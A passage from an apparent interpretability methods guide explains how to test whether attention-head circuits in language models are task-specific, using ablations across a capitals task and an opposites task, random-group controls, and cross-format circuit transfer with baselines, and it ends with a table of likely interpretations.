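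In a multilingual model, changing the language of a prompt affected the circuit less than changing the order of the names. Circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts clustered first by name order and only then by language. The model used many of the same components in all four languages, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language. Translating prompts may therefore be a weaker test of a name-completion circuit than reordering the names.

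### Testing another task and another format

To test whether a group of heads is specific to capitals, a researcher needs an unrelated task in the same format. Prompts such as "The opposite of hot is" have nearly the same layout as "The capital of France is" but require different knowledge. The researcher finds a group of heads for each task, then tests how ablating each group affects both tasks.

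Suppose that removing the capitals group reduces accuracy by 60 points on capitals and 20 on opposites, while removing the opposites group reduces it by 30 on capitals and 50 on opposites. On each task, removing the task's own group reduces accuracy by 30 points more than removing the other group, so both groups are fairly specific. If removing the capitals group instead reduced accuracy by 60 points on both tasks, and removing the opposites group reduced it by 30 on both, the specificity gap would be 30 on capitals and −30 on opposites. The capitals group would then be more important in general, which a test on capitals alone would not reveal.

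The model should do well on both tasks before ablation, and the researcher should also measure log-probability in case accuracy falls close to zero. For each group, the researcher should also ablate random groups from the same layers as controls. A related task can then show what a task-specific group contributes. If ablating the group also damages answers about currencies but not about opposites, the group probably carries information about the country, not just its capital.

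The researcher should next test capitals in a new format, such as direct questions, and check whether the same heads correlate and matter there. The researcher can also extract a circuit from each format and run it on the other, replacing all signals outside the circuit with those from altered prompts. The score F measures how much of the model's performance each circuit recovers. As a baseline, a second circuit extracted from the original format shows how much circuits differ between extractions. A circuit of the same size from the opposites task serves as a second baseline, because a large enough circuit will transfer to almost any task, just as the whole model would always score 1.

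| Heads recur in the new format | Circuit transfers to the new format | Ablation mostly spares the unrelated task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A circuit for capitals that works in both formats |
| Yes | Yes | No | General-purpose parts |
| No | Yes | Yes | One computation that different parts can carry out |
| No | No | Yes | A circuit for capitals in one format, or an incomplete circuit |
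| No | No | No | Parts that process the original format |

Even a group with the first pattern may depend on different earlier heads in each format, as L9H9 does. To find out, the researcher would have to ablate those heads in each format and check whether the group's activity changes.
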